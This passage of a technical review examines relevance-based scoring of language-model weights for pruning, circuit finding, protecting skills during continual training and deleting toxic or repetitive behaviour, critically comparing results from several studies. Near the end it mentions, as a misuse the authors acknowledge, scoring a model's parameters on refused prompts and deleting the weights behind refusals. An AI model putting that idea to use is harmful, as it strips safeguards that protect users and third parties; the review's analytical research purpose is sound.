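| TinyLlama, perplexity | 7.98 | 11.85 | 11.52 | 24.42 |
| Llama-2-7B, perplexity | 5.48 | 7.14 | 6.94 | 16.13 |
| Llama-3-8B, perplexity | 6.13 | 9.82 | 9.86 | 206.82 |
| TinyLlama, accuracy (%) | 48.74 | 44.71 | 45.46 | 41.38 |
| Llama-2-7B, accuracy (%) | 59.67 | 54.72 | 55.92 | 51.26 |
| Llama-3-8B, accuracy (%) | 63.91 | 55.18 | 57.07 | 38.77 |

Wanda is ahead on five of the six measures. LRP leads only on perplexity for Llama-3-8B, by 0.04, which is less than the standard error of its own result (0.05). On the individual tests, Wanda is ahead in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and test. Its largest lead is 4.3 points, for Llama-3-8B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. LRP's perplexity on TinyLlama improved with many more examples, but at ordinary sample sizes an engineer who just wants a smaller model has little reason to run the backward pass that LRP requires.

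Deleting half the weights harmed the models with both methods. Llama-3-8B's average accuracy fell by 6.8 points with Wanda and 8.7 with LRP, and deleting 60 percent of the weights usually did severe damage. The averages understate some failures. After pruning by weight size, Llama-3-8B scored 25.00 percent on the harder of two sets of science questions, the score expected from guessing among four options.

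A small change in score on one test is weak evidence that a model's ability has changed. On BoolQ, TinyLlama scored 61.07 percent intact and 63.63 percent after Wanda had removed half of its weights. Pruning probably didn't make it better at reading. A pruned model can gain a few points by answering "yes" slightly more often if "yes" is the more common answer.

This experiment is a weak test of whether LRP can locate the parameters used for a particular task. General text isn't specific to any one task, and deleting the lowest-ranked half of the weights in each row gives no information about the highest-ranked weights.

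### Extracting a circuit

Hatefi and colleagues tested indirect object identification in OPT-125M, the small model that had to choose between names like Anna and Tom. They deleted a growing share of the weights in the feed-forward matrices, starting with the lowest-scoring, and measured accuracy as they went. As long as accuracy stays flat, the deleted weights were redundant. A sharp drop means the deletion has reached weights the task needs. A later drop means a smaller circuit can still do the task.

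The circuits found with LRP preserved performance on the task with the fewest weights, followed by those found with Wanda. Circuits found from gradients or neuron activations were considerably larger. Deleting whole neurons instead of single weights also left larger circuits, because keeping a neuron in this model means keeping all 768 of its incoming weights, including any that aren't used for the task.

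These results compare each method at its best setting, which was ranking weights within each row for Wanda and across all layers for LRP and gradients. If 95 percent of the weights in every row are deleted, a unit that has nothing to do with names keeps 5 percent of its weights, while a unit that is essential to the choice loses 95 percent. A single ranking across all layers can remove the irrelevant unit completely and keep the essential one intact, but it requires scores that are comparable across layers, and Wanda's aren't. LRP's advantage over Wanda therefore probably comes more from identifying which units matter than from ranking the inputs within a unit.

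All the applicable methods did poorly when the same comparison was made by removing whole attention heads. Wanda didn't apply, because it scores weights and a head has no single weight of its own. Hatefi and colleagues conclude that all the heads work together on this task. But performance could also drop early because every method ranked the heads badly, or because setting a head's output to zero disturbs later layers more than the loss of its information does. Heads aren't always indispensable, since Voita and colleagues removed most of them from their translation model by learning which ones to keep while the rest of the model adapted.

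If a model can still do a task when only the circuit is kept, the circuit is sufficient for that task, but the model may not need it, and the circuit may also serve other tasks. In larger models, Li and Subramani deleted the neurons that recurred across examples of the same name task, and accuracy did not fall. The OPT-125M results lack measurements of how deleting the circuit affects the name task and other tasks.

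### Damage that belongs to no task

Datta and colleagues removed the weights ranked highest by weight-adjusted gradient and found a much larger effect. Llama-3.2-3B collapsed after losing about 1,500 weights, and Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B collapsed after losing at most two weights per million. Removing equally large sets of weights with the highest or lowest values, or the highest or lowest gradients, did much less damage.

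A negative score implies that deleting the weight will lower the loss, but the models collapsed whether Datta and colleagues deleted the weights with the most positive scores or those with the most negative ones. The score is reliable only for smaller changes than deletion. An extreme score evidently marks a weight that the model needs, but engineers can't use its sign to predict whether deletion will help.

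The location of these weights is another reason for caution. In Gemma3-12B, most of the selected weights were in the last layers, whether the examples came from coding, mathematics or common sense. One of the last layers, with 224 million weights, held up to 6,665 of the roughly 24,000 selected. Average scores per layer differed between tasks and tended to be higher in the early and middle layers. Looking only at the most extreme weights would therefore miss these differences and place every task at the end of the model.

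A weight can be essential to a task without being specific to it, because every task uses some of the same weights. The last layers, for example, help turn the residual stream into logits for any text. If a weight there keeps one very large entry of a token's vector at its usual size, deleting that weight changes the divisor in the next normalisation and so rescales all the other entries. This would harm every task, including mathematics. Nobody has shown that this happened in these models, but output like the endlessly repeated "Greg" suggests a general breakdown. Another reply from a damaged model was fluent but wrong, dividing Greg's $20 among three siblings and leaving out Greg himself. That looks more like a fault in reasoning, though one wrong answer is hardly evidence that the damage was specific.

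Deleting random weights from the same last-layer matrices would show whether the collapse comes from the selected weights' relevance scores or from their location. To test whether the damage is specific to the task, one could also delete weights chosen on mathematics problems and then test the model on code.

Studies have found that removing a whole layer can damage performance broadly or mainly on one kind of task. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) describes "cornerstone" layers, some of them early in the model, and removing just one often reduces performance to random guessing. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance*, removing layer 16 of the OLMo model lowered accuracy by an average of 66 percent across ten data sets. Removing layer 14 lowered it by about 41 percent on a mathematics set but only about 1 percent on a coding set, which makes layer 14 a reasonable candidate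 for a layer specific to mathematics. Removing layer 16 damages mathematics more reliably, but it doesn't help locate mathematical parameters because it damages other tasks too.

### When a second path takes over

Deleting weights one at a time can miss weights that matter. Suppose a model can recognise the right name along two paths, one through weight A and the other through weight B. Each weight supplies 1 to the same unit, whose output can't exceed 1. A separate weight C adds 0.4 to the result. The total output is 1.4, and it stays at 1.4 if only A or only B is deleted.

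| Weight | Fall in output if deleted alone | Weight times gradient | Full-share relevance | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Deleting weights A and B together lowers the output from 1.4 to 0.4. But as with the capped unit described at the start, each seems dispensable on its own, because deleting it alone doesn't change the output and its gradient is zero. An engineer who relied on either test might delete both.

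Relevance does better if the engineer must delete two weights. It ranks C lowest, so the engineer deletes C and one of the two paths, and the output falls only to 1.0. But if the engineer must delete only one weight, following the same ranking means deleting C, which lowers the output by 0.4, when deleting A or B would not have lowered it at all. Measuring again after each deletion gives the best choice in both cases. Once A is gone, B's effect rises from 0 to 1, so C becomes the better weight to delete next.

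Spare paths also complicate the other half of the removal test. The model can still do the task after A is deleted, even though A contributes to it and the map ranks A first. Before rejecting such a map, a researcher should delete a larger group of top-ranked weights, or delete all the weights except the selected ones and see whether the model can still do the task.

The opposite arrangement makes weights look more important than they are. If the output is the product of two factors, as in a gate or a query–key score, deleting the weight behind either factor reduces the output to zero. With an output of 1, the two separate effects add up to 2. Splitting the product equally gives each weight a score of 0.5, the same as A and B. A single score per weight therefore can't show whether another weight can replace it or whether both are needed, even though deleting a weight has completely different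 results in the two cases.

### Shapley values for weights

The Shapley value, used earlier to justify splitting a product in half, is an attempt to account for these interactions. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the weights in the set $S$ are active, the score of weight $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\text{order}}\big[\,v(\text{earlier weights and } i) - v(\text{earlier weights})\,\big].$$

Weight A adds 1 if it joins before B and 0 if it joins after, so its average contribution is 0.5. *Shapley Value as Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning* (2020) interprets a unit's score, when $v$ measures the loss, as the expected rise in loss from deleting that unit after a random subset of the other units has already been removed.

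Calculating this exactly takes a run of the model for every possible subset. Thirty weights have more than a billion subsets, and a language model has billions of weights. Sampling random orders works for a few dozen layers, which is how the cornerstone study scored them. For single weights, researchers approximate the loss instead. If $g_i$ is the gradient for weight $w_i$, and $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which that gradient changes with weight $w_j$, then deleting a set $S$ raises the loss by roughly

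$$-\sum_{i\in S} w_i g_i + \tfrac12\sum_{i,j\in S} w_i w_j H_{ij}.$$

The first sum treats every weight separately, and the second contains the interactions. In a random order, each member of a pair arrives last half of the time, so each gets half of what the pair does jointly. *One Algorithm, Two Goals* (2026) uses the same halving in its proof. The Shapley value of this approximation is

$$\phi_i = -w_i g_i + \tfrac12\,w_i\sum_j H_{ij}w_j ,$$

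which is the weight-adjusted gradient plus a correction for curvature and for the other weights. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Shapley*, make such a correction affordable by estimating the curvature from Fisher information one block of weights at a time, so that one backward pass is enough. Working in blocks presumably leaves out interactions between weights in different blocks, which is where a spare path through another layer would be.

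A more basic weakness is that the approximation uses only the model's behaviour close to its current weights. Weights A and B together supply 2 to a unit with a limit of 1, so small changes to them don't affect the output. The gradient and curvature are therefore zero, and the approximate Shapley values of A and B are zero instead of 0.5, even though the output would collapse if both paths were removed.

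Even exact Shapley values aren't ideal for pruning. *A Cooperation Index for Model Pruning* finds that they systematically overrate redundant parameters, because the average includes orders in which a parameter's substitutes haven't joined yet. This is why C, at 0.4, ranked below A and B, even though either of those could be removed alone without loss. The paper proposes measuring how fast a parameter's contribution shrinks as others join. The contributions of A and B fall from 1 to 0, while C's stays at 0.4, so this measure would mark A and B as redundant.

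### Learned masks

Another approach searches for a good set of parts instead of scoring each one. A learned mask assigns each part of the model an adjustable number between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the part alone and 0 disables it. Training changes the mask while the model's own weights stay fixed. The training objective rewards preserving the task and usually penalises keeping too many parts. Because many parts are partly disabled at once, training can reveal that A and B are substitutes and that a gate depends on both factors.

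*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) introduced a mask without the penalty. At each training step, the method picks a random number of parts to keep and adjusts the scores so that the highest-ranked parts preserve the answer as well as possible. This produces one ranking that should work for circuits of any size.

They compared it with AttnLRP and other methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, using 12 combinations of task and model. The tasks were name identification, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and the models ranged from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. For each ranking, they kept the top fraction $p$ of the parts and replaced the activations of all the others with those from an altered prompt. If $D_p$ is the resulting logit difference between the right answer and the answer to the altered prompt, then

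$$\text{faithfulness}(p) = \frac{D_p - D_0}{D_1 - D_0}.$$

Faithfulness is 0 when every part is replaced and 1 when the model is intact. It can exceed 1 because replacing parts that work against the right answer raises the logit difference. The score is the area under the faithfulness curve as $p$ goes from almost 0 to 1. A random ranking scores about 0.25.

| Method | Average score | Passes per task |
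|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.46 | 100–1,000 |
| RelP | 0.72 | 100–1,000 |
| Replacing one part at a time and measuring the effect | 1.15 | 63,000–144,000 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 1.30 | 1,000–10,000 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 100–1,000 |
| Node Pruning, a learned mask | 1.35 | 3,000 |
| DBM, a learned mask | 1.48 | 3,000 |
| Matryoshka | 2.06 | 500 |

AttnLRP was nearly three times as good as multiplying inputs by gradients and matched integrated gradients with a tenth of the backward passes. It was also close to Node Pruning. RelP's low score is surprising because its estimates had correlated closely with activation patching on the name task. In this test, its ranking scored 0.25 on that task with GPT-2 small, no better than chance.

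The score of 1.15 for replacing one part at a time may explain some of this. That method measures effects without approximation, yet it ranked parts less well than AttnLRP did. Individual effects aren't the right information for choosing a set when parts can replace or depend on one another. The reverse experiment, restoring one part at a time in a run on the altered prompt, averaged only 0.28. Restoring a single part achieves little if it needs other parts that are still disabled.

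The learned masks had an advantage because they were trained to maximise the same logit difference that the benchmark measures. A mask can score well above 1 by finding parts that oppose the right answer, which is useful but different from finding the parts that produce it. The area also gives most of its weight to large circuits, since half of the horizontal axis covers circuits with 50 to 100 percent of the parts. Arora and colleagues therefore added a measure that rewards small circuits. Node Pruning and DBM, which were trained for one circuit size, did worse on this measure than even input times gradient. Matryoshka's results ranged from slightly worse than integrated gradients to better, depending on which parts it ranked.

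The comparison covers attention heads and whole feed-forward networks, so its scores don't show how well AttnLRP ranks individual weights. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 feed-forward networks, but about 124 million weights. AttnLRP's rankings were fairly similar to Matryoshka's. Where weaker gradient methods disagreed with Matryoshka, they disagreed about the feed-forward networks, which is relevant to weight maps because feed-forward matrices hold most of a model's weights.

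### Measuring accuracy instead of estimating it

The most direct score is the accuracy a model loses when a part is removed. *Rethinking Layer Relevance* tested this on Llama-3-8B by removing layers until a quarter of the model was gone. It measured every remaining layer again after each removal, because removing one layer can change the importance of the others. Each method chose layers using a task's training examples, and the table shows average accuracy on the test examples of eight tasks.

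| How layers were chosen | Average accuracy (%) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 69.99 | |
| Measured accuracy | 67.49 | 4.6 hours |
| Cosine similarity of a layer's input and output | 59.54 | 9 minutes |
| Measured perplexity | 54.88 | 4.6 hours |
| Taylor estimate of the change in loss | 52.39 | 10.4 hours |

Choosing layers to remove by measured accuracy gave the best result, by almost eight points. On BoolQ, the smaller model scored 84.04 percent, compared with 82.02 for the intact one. The Taylor estimate, which is closely related to weight times gradient, did worst. It had roughly the same weakness as in the experiment by Datta and colleagues, because removing a layer is far too large a change for an estimate based on small changes. The comparison didn't include LRP.

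Perplexity performed poorly, even though it also requires removing each layer and running the model, and took just as long. It measures how well the model predicts text, not whether it answers correctly. A map could therefore pass a removal test that reports only perplexity, even if it misses the parameters the task needs.

Choosing layers by measured accuracy was also more sensitive to the examples used than choosing them by cosine similarity. When one pruned model had to do all eight tasks, choosing layers with a mixture of training examples from all of them gave 65.04 percent accuracy. Using web text from C4 instead gave 50.23 percent, below the 60.10 percent from cosine similarity.

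Measuring weights one at a time this way is impractical. If each test took a second, testing every weight in Llama-3.2-3B once would take about a century, and the results would still miss redundant paths. A workable compromise is to rank the weights by relevance, divide them into a few hundred groups, and measure how accuracy changes when each group is deleted in turn, repeating the measurements after every deletion that becomes permanent.

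## Using the scores to protect or remove parameters

To preserve an old skill while training a model on something new, an engineer can freeze the weights with the highest importance scores for that skill. Engineers can also try to remove a behaviour by deleting its highest-scoring weights. In both cases, the outcome depends on the scores and on how they are used to change the model.

### Forgetting and the gradient gate

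Training on a new task adjusts each weight to lower the loss on the new examples. That loss doesn't measure performance on earlier tasks, so training can overwrite weights that earlier tasks depend on. Researchers call the resulting drop in performance on those tasks catastrophic forgetting. The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes saved examples of the old tasks into the new training data, but companies often can't keep those examples because of privacy or storage constraints.

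Liu and colleagues keep importance scores instead of examples. When the model learns task $t$, each weight's past importance is its highest score on any earlier task, with negative values set to zero:

$$\bar R_w = \max\Big(0,\ \max_{\tau<t} R_w^{(\tau)}\Big), \qquad \tilde g_w = (1-\bar R_w)\,g_w .$$

Here $g_w$ is the ordinary gradient and $\tilde g_w$ is the one that training uses. The scores lie between −1 and 1 after rescaling, so the factor $1-\bar R_w$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the fraction of the gradient that is kept. A weight that scored 0.8 on summarising and 0.1 on financial questions has a past importance of 0.8, so training uses only 20 percent of its gradient while the model learns to complete code.

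The method needs to store only one number per weight, the running maximum of its scores. But training the separate model copies that supply the scores roughly doubles the total amount of training.

Taking the maximum across tasks gives a weight that scores 0.3 on each of five tasks no more protection than one that scores 0.3 on a single task. The maximum can also never fall, so each new task leaves the model slightly less able to learn the next.

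The gate also barely reduces the gradients of most weights, because most scores are probably much smaller than the largest one in their block. For example, a weight with an importance of 0.01 keeps 99 percent of its gradient.

### What the gate achieved

Liu and colleagues tested the gate on two benchmarks, Concept-1K and TRACE. Concept-1K has ten tasks about different concepts. They used seven tasks from TRACE, including classifying financial text, summarising meetings, completing code and answering science questions. They trained all of GPT-2's weights on Concept-1K, and trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on both benchmarks with LoRA. They compared the gate with plain sequential training, replay, freezing the lower layers, and elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the Fisher-based penalty described earlier.

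| Average score over all tasks | Concept-1K, Llama | Concept-1K, GPT-2 | TRACE, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance gate | 16.35 | 7.92 | 41.99 |
| Sequential training | 13.75 | 5.87 | 36.45 |
| Replay | 13.58 | 7.57 | 33.36 |
| Frozen lower layers | 13.37 | 6.17 | 33.05 |
| EWC | 13.33 | 0.10 | 22.68 |

The gate has the best average in every column. On Concept-1K with Llama, it also has the best score on all ten tasks. With GPT-2, Liu and colleagues write that it was best on nine of ten, but their table shows five outright wins, a tie with replay and four losses. Its lead over replay with GPT-2 is 0.35 points, and without repeated runs there is no way to tell whether such a small lead would hold with a different random seed.

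On TRACE, the first two tasks in the sequence improved by 14.5 and 17.0 points over sequential training, which accounts for about four fifths of the net gain. This pattern is consistent with less forgetting, because the model goes through the most further training after learning the earliest tasks. On GPT-2, the gate raised the score on the first task from 3.71 to 9.78 but lowered the score on the last from 10.58 to 9.00, the usual trade-off between retaining old tasks and learning new ones.

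Llama's results on Concept-1K fit this account less well. The gate raised the score on the last task from 15.57 to 17.28, even though the model had just learned that task and had no time to forget it. Preserving the earlier concepts may have helped the model learn the new ones, or the gated run may have trained better for an unrelated reason. Scores taken right after each task would help separate learning from forgetting, but the tables give only one score per task.

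Some of the baselines look weak. With Llama, replay did worse than sequential training on both benchmarks. Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger models learn transferable knowledge and gain less from seeing old examples again. But in *FGGM* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), replay beat sequential training overall on the eight TRACE tasks, by 51.64 to 49.22, with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.

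### Why the EWC baseline is suspect

EWC adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\big(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}}\big)^2 .$$

$F_i$ is the Fisher importance of weight $i$ for the earlier tasks, $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$ is its value before the new training, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\lambda$ is zero, there is no penalty and EWC is the same as sequential training. Trying several values of $\lambda$, including zero, and keeping the best should therefore work about as well as sequential training or better. But Liu and colleagues' EWC scored 22.68 on TRACE, against 36.45 for sequential training, and 0.10 with GPT-2, against 5.87. They don't report which value of $\lambda$ they used.

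They attribute the failure to poor estimates of Fisher information in language models. Fisher scores are known to shrink towards zero when a model is confident. But scores that are too small weaken the penalty, and training with a weak penalty should perform about as well as sequential training, not far worse.

A penalty that is much too strong would explain the GPT-2 result. The EWC model scored only 0.24 even on the last task, which no later training could have made it forget, so it hardly learned that task. The TRACE result is stranger, because EWC scored 0, 1 and 0 on three tasks but beat sequential training on three of the other four. If the columns follow the order in which Liu and colleagues list the tasks, the three failures are summarising meetings, completing code and simplifying text, which are the tasks that need longer answers. A summary scores exactly zero only if it has nothing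 in common with the reference, so the model may have been producing empty or broken replies. This suggests a fault in the training run or the grading more than a bad choice of weights.

In the FGGM experiments, which used much the same benchmark, EWC performed about as well as sequential training. It scored 49.69 on the TRACE tasks and 50.81 on a set of general tests, compared with 49.22 and 50.89 for sequential training.

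### Slowing a weight and tethering it

Even a well-tuned EWC would not be a clean comparison, because a gate and a penalty affect a weight differently. Suppose an old task left a weight $\theta$ at 0, the new task's loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, which is lowest at $\theta=1$, and the learning rate is 0.1.

| | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1 |
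| Gate that passes 20 percent | 0.18 | 0.87 | 1 |
| EWC with $\lambda F = 4$ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

The gate slows changes to a weight, so with enough training a gated weight reaches the same value as an unprotected one, unless its importance is exactly 1. The penalty instead pulls the weight toward its old value.

The gate can still have a lasting effect when a change in another weight can replace the change it limits. For example, if the new task's loss is $\tfrac12(a+b-1)^2$, which is zero when the weights $a$ and $b$ add up to 1, and both weights start at 0, then each ends at 0.5 without protection. If the gate passes 20 percent of the gradient for $a$ and all of it for $b$, then $a$ moves a fifth as far as $b$, and training stops at about $a = 0.17$ and $b = 0.83$, where the loss is zero. The gate therefore relies on the spare capacity of large networks. EWC with $\lambda F = 4$ on $a$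 alone would protect $a$ more strongly, leaving it at 0 and $b$ at 1.

So if the gate beats EWC, the reason could be the scores, the mechanism or the tuning.

### Adam and the vanishing gate

There is a more serious problem with multiplying gradients, which comes from the optimiser. Language models are usually trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each weight's average gradient by the typical size of its gradients. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, the update is

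$$\Delta\theta = -\,\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ is a running average of the gradient, $v$ is a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, typically $10^{-8}$. If a gate multiplies every gradient by the same positive number $c$, then $m$ becomes $cm$ and $\sqrt v$ becomes $c\sqrt v$. The two factors of $c$ cancel.

With a steady gradient of 0.001, the ungated step is 0.99999 times the learning rate, and a gate of 0.2 reduces it to 0.99995 times the learning rate. The gate was meant to shrink the step by 80 percent but shrinks it by only 0.004 percent. In the example with two weights, Adam would move both at the same speed and leave them at 0.5 each, as if there were no gate.

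Liu and colleagues' gate is constant in this sense, because a weight's past importance doesn't change while the model learns a task. The gate's effect doesn't cancel if the gate is exactly zero, because a zero gradient produces no step, although AdamW still shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, regardless of the gate. It also doesn't fully cancel when gradients are as small as $\epsilon$. And if the engineer carries the running averages over from one task to the next, $v$ still reflects the earlier, larger gradients for a while, so the gate has some effect at the start of a task.

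Liu and colleagues don't say which optimiser they used. The FGGM experiments and *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2* (Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas, 2025) used AdamW, and *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Adam. If Liu and colleagues also used Adam or AdamW and applied the gate to the gradient, as in their formula, then the gate barely slowed changes to most of the weights it was supposed to protect, and something else produced the gains. If they used plain gradient descent, or applied the gate to the update Adam computed, then the gate worked as they describe.

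Multiplying the finished step by $1-\bar R_w$ avoids the cancellation and is no harder to program. Comparing how far the high-scoring weights move with and without the gate is an easy way to check an existing run for it. EWC is less exposed to the cancellation because its penalty adds a term to the gradient that pulls each weight towards its old value, instead of rescaling the existing gradient.

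### A fair test of the scores

Testing whether relevance identifies the right weights requires keeping the gate fixed and changing only the scores. Scores from different methods have different distributions, so putting raw Fisher scores into the gate would also change the overall amount of protection. One solution is to sort the gate values from the relevance run and reassign them within each matrix in the order of the Fisher scores. Both runs then have the same gate values, assigned to different weights.

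| Scores in the gate | What a result as good as relevance would mean |
|---|---|
| Fisher importance | The gate matters, and relevance adds nothing to it |
| Weight times gradient | The special propagation rules add nothing |
| Relevance scores shuffled within each matrix | It doesn't matter which weights in a matrix the gate slows |
| The same average gate for every weight | A lower learning rate would have been enough |

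The shuffled run would be especially useful for the Llama results. The entries of LoRA's thin matrices need not correspond between separately trained copies, so the gate may have slowed their updates more or less at random, which can also reduce forgetting.

FGGM comes closest to this test because it uses Fisher scores in a gate, but it reverses the idea. It computes Fisher importance on the new task and trains only the weights that matter most for that task, about 30 percent in the main experiment. It needs no data from old tasks. Because the gate is either 0 or 1, Adam doesn't cancel its effect. Before choosing which weights to train, Tan and colleagues add up the scores of all the weights that feed a unit, so those weights are frozen or trained together. Results were slightly worse without this step.

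| Qwen2-1.5B | General tests | TRACE tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.45 | 31.19 |
| Sequential training | 50.89 | 49.22 |
| FGGM, 50 percent of weights trained | 53.81 | 49.56 |
| FGGM, 30 percent | 55.75 | 46.00 |
| FGGM, 10 percent | 57.65 | 40.12 |

Training half of the weights did better than sequential training on both measures, although the gain on TRACE is only 0.34 points. When less than half were trained, each improvement on the general tests came with a loss on the new tasks. A method called MIGU, which uses the size of a layer's outputs instead of Fisher scores, reached 55.21 and 44.08 with the same share of weights as the middle FGGM row. The two methods use much the same mask, and Fisher scores did better by 0.5 and 1.9 points. There is no comparison with a random mask of the same size.

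### Where Fisher-based protection worked

Two other studies provide good evidence that Fisher scores can be useful in large models. Šliogeris and colleagues trained all the weights of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on Lithuanian web text, using EWC to preserve the model's existing knowledge. They computed Fisher importance on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions in English, and tried six penalty strengths from 0 to $10^{12}$.

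Without the penalty, accuracy clearly dropped, in many cases below the original model's. With EWC, the model forgot less on all seven English benchmarks and did better on five of the seven in Lithuanian. It kept its ability to solve school mathematics problems, which the web text rarely requires, only at penalty strengths above about $10^6$. The strongest penalty left the model close to the original, so it had barely learned anything new. But this penalty did not break the model, which makes the zeros in Liu and colleagues' EWC run seem even odder.

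The Gemma 2 study also has gaps. Šliogeris and colleagues used MMLU both to compute the scores and as one of the seven tests, and they compared EWC with no other method. Most importantly, they did not include a run in which every weight gets the same penalty. The study therefore shows that penalizing changes to the weights helps, but not that Fisher importance is a good way to choose which weights to protect.

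Zheng and colleagues did include such a run, but with an image model. They divided the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into ten tasks and used LoRA to train the model on one task after another. In the table, stability is 100 minus the average drop in a task's accuracy by the end of training, as a percentage of its best accuracy. Plasticity is the accuracy right after learning a task, as a percentage of the accuracy of a model trained only on that task.

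| Penalty | Final accuracy (%) | Stability | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.99 | 87.56 | 98.86 |
| Equal for all weights | 83.02 | 92.26 | 94.63 |
| Fisher, computed once in advance | 83.87 | 93.15 | 94.74 |
| Fisher for each thin matrix separately | 86.41 | 94.23 | 96.47 |
| Fisher for their product, updated after each task | 87.91 | 94.45 | 97.99 |

An equal penalty reduced forgetting but made learning harder by about as much, so final accuracy did not change. Fisher scores computed once, on all the data in advance, improved on this by only 0.85 points. The large gain came when Zheng and colleagues recomputed the scores on the current model after each task. This matters for Liu and colleagues' method, because its scores come from other copies of the model and are never updated on the copy that learns the tasks in sequence.

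The two bottom rows concern the fact that different thin matrices in LoRA can have the same product, which also undermines comparisons between runs. Penalising or gating the entries of the thin matrices therefore restricts harmless changes that leave the product the same. Penalising the product avoids this problem. It requires a Fisher score for every entry of the full matrix, which raised memory use during training from about 18 to 24 gigabytes but added only a few seconds to a ten-minute run.

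Zheng and colleagues' penalty improved final accuracy over unprotected LoRA by 3.7 to 19.9 points across four image benchmarks. They also tested it with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on sequences of four text classification tasks, where it averaged 63.08 percent, compared with 60.01 and 60.30 for two rival LoRA methods. They report no unprotected run for language, so these results show that EWC can be competitive there, but not how much it reduces forgetting.

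Their experiments also confirm that the penalty strength, $\lambda$, matters a great deal. They tried values from 10 to $10^{10}$ and got the best results near $10^7$. Very weak penalties, up to about $10^4$, tended to lower accuracy at first. With an exact calculation of Fisher importance, the best value was $10^5$. This fits van de Ven's finding that the right strength depends on how the scores are computed.

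Old scores also go out of date. As the model learned more tasks, the direction of the Fisher scores drifted, although the ranking of the weights changed much less. Zheng and colleagues made old scores fade by multiplying the running total by a constant after each task. In a test with one random seed, final accuracy was 88.22 percent with a constant of 0.3, 87.64 percent when old scores never faded, and 86.63 percent when only the latest task counted. The differences are small, but they don't support a rule like Liu and colleagues' maximum, under which protection can only grow.

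### Removing toxic and repetitive replies

Hatefi and colleagues instead used relevance to choose what to delete. Using the difference score described earlier, they selected 100 neurons to reduce toxicity and about 7,000 individual weights to reduce repetition, all from the first feed-forward matrices of OPT-125M. Each of these neurons has 768 incoming weights, so the toxicity edit covers 76,800 weights, far more than the repetition edit.

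On average, the first deletion made replies less toxic and the second made them less repetitive, with little or no effect on perplexity. Results for individual prompts varied. Deleting just 20 neurons also made replies less repetitive. Larger deletions damaged the model's general performance, while very small ones changed little, so the number of parameters to delete has to be tuned.

Besides risking overfitting, testing on the scoring prompts biases the result, because Hatefi and colleagues chose prompts that drew extreme replies from the original model. A reply that already scores at least 0.9 out of 1 for toxicity has little room to get worse, so almost any disturbance to the model will lower the average. Suppose the replies average 0.95, a deletion changes one in five of them, and the new replies average 0.5. The overall average drops to 0.86 even if the deleted neurons had nothing to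 do with toxicity. The repetition prompts have the same bias.

The same bias helps every method, so comparing relevance with other scores is more informative than the size of the drop in toxicity or repetition. Removing neurons chosen by relevance reduced both more than removing neurons chosen by Wanda or by gradients, with a similar effect on perplexity. Deleting random neurons would show how much of the drop comes simply from disturbing the model.

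The measure of repetition has weaknesses too. It divides the number of distinct tokens by the total number, so shorter replies tend to score better, and a string of unrelated words scores perfectly. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because it measures how well the model predicts human text, not the quality of its own. Much of the repetition also comes from always taking the most likely next token, as Hatefi and colleagues did, which they note is prone to loops. Sampling tokens in proportion to their probability often breaks such loops without changing the weights, so it would be the natural baseline.

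Deletion is an appealing way to reduce toxicity because it takes little compute and needs no fine-tuning. Hatefi and colleagues acknowledge that the same method could also do harm. Someone could score a model's parameters on prompts it refuses to answer, then delete the weights behind the refusals.

### Does finding a behaviour help to change it?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether finding where a behaviour is located helps an engineer change it, using facts stored in GPT-J, a 2021 model. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that adds noise to the subject of a sentence, then restores the original activations one place at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. They then rewrote the fact by changing the weights of a feed-forward layer, and repeated this for different layers.

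Editing the layers that tracing picked out worked no better than editing other layers. The choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result did. The main exception was a version of the task that closely resembled tracing, in which the edit had to restore the right answer despite the noise.

The residual stream makes this result less puzzling. If an early layer adds 3 to the logit of "Paris", an editor can remove that 3 in the early layer or add −3 in a later one. Both edits change the answer, and the later one may be easier to make, so successfully editing a layer doesn't prove that the fact was stored there. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows that well-optimised edits in randomly chosen places can even work as well as training the whole model.

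Deletion depends more on location than rewriting does, because setting a weight to zero can only remove what that weight was contributing. Protection also depends on location, in this case where the old skill is stored. In addition, causal tracing scores whole activations, so the finding about GPT-J doesn't carry over directly to relevance scores for single weights.

Later work suggests that the location of an edit can affect how well it lasts. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, compared edits to the parts of a model that look up facts with edits to parts chosen mainly for their effect on the output. Edits to the lookup parts held up better when the question came in another format, and made it harder to teach the model the unwanted fact again. Relevance propagation also starts from the output, so weights with high scores may express a behaviour rather than hold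 the knowledge behind it. Hatefi and colleagues did not test whether toxicity came back after a little further training. That test would take little compute on a model as small as OPT-125M, and would help show whether the deletion had removed the behaviour or only blocked it.
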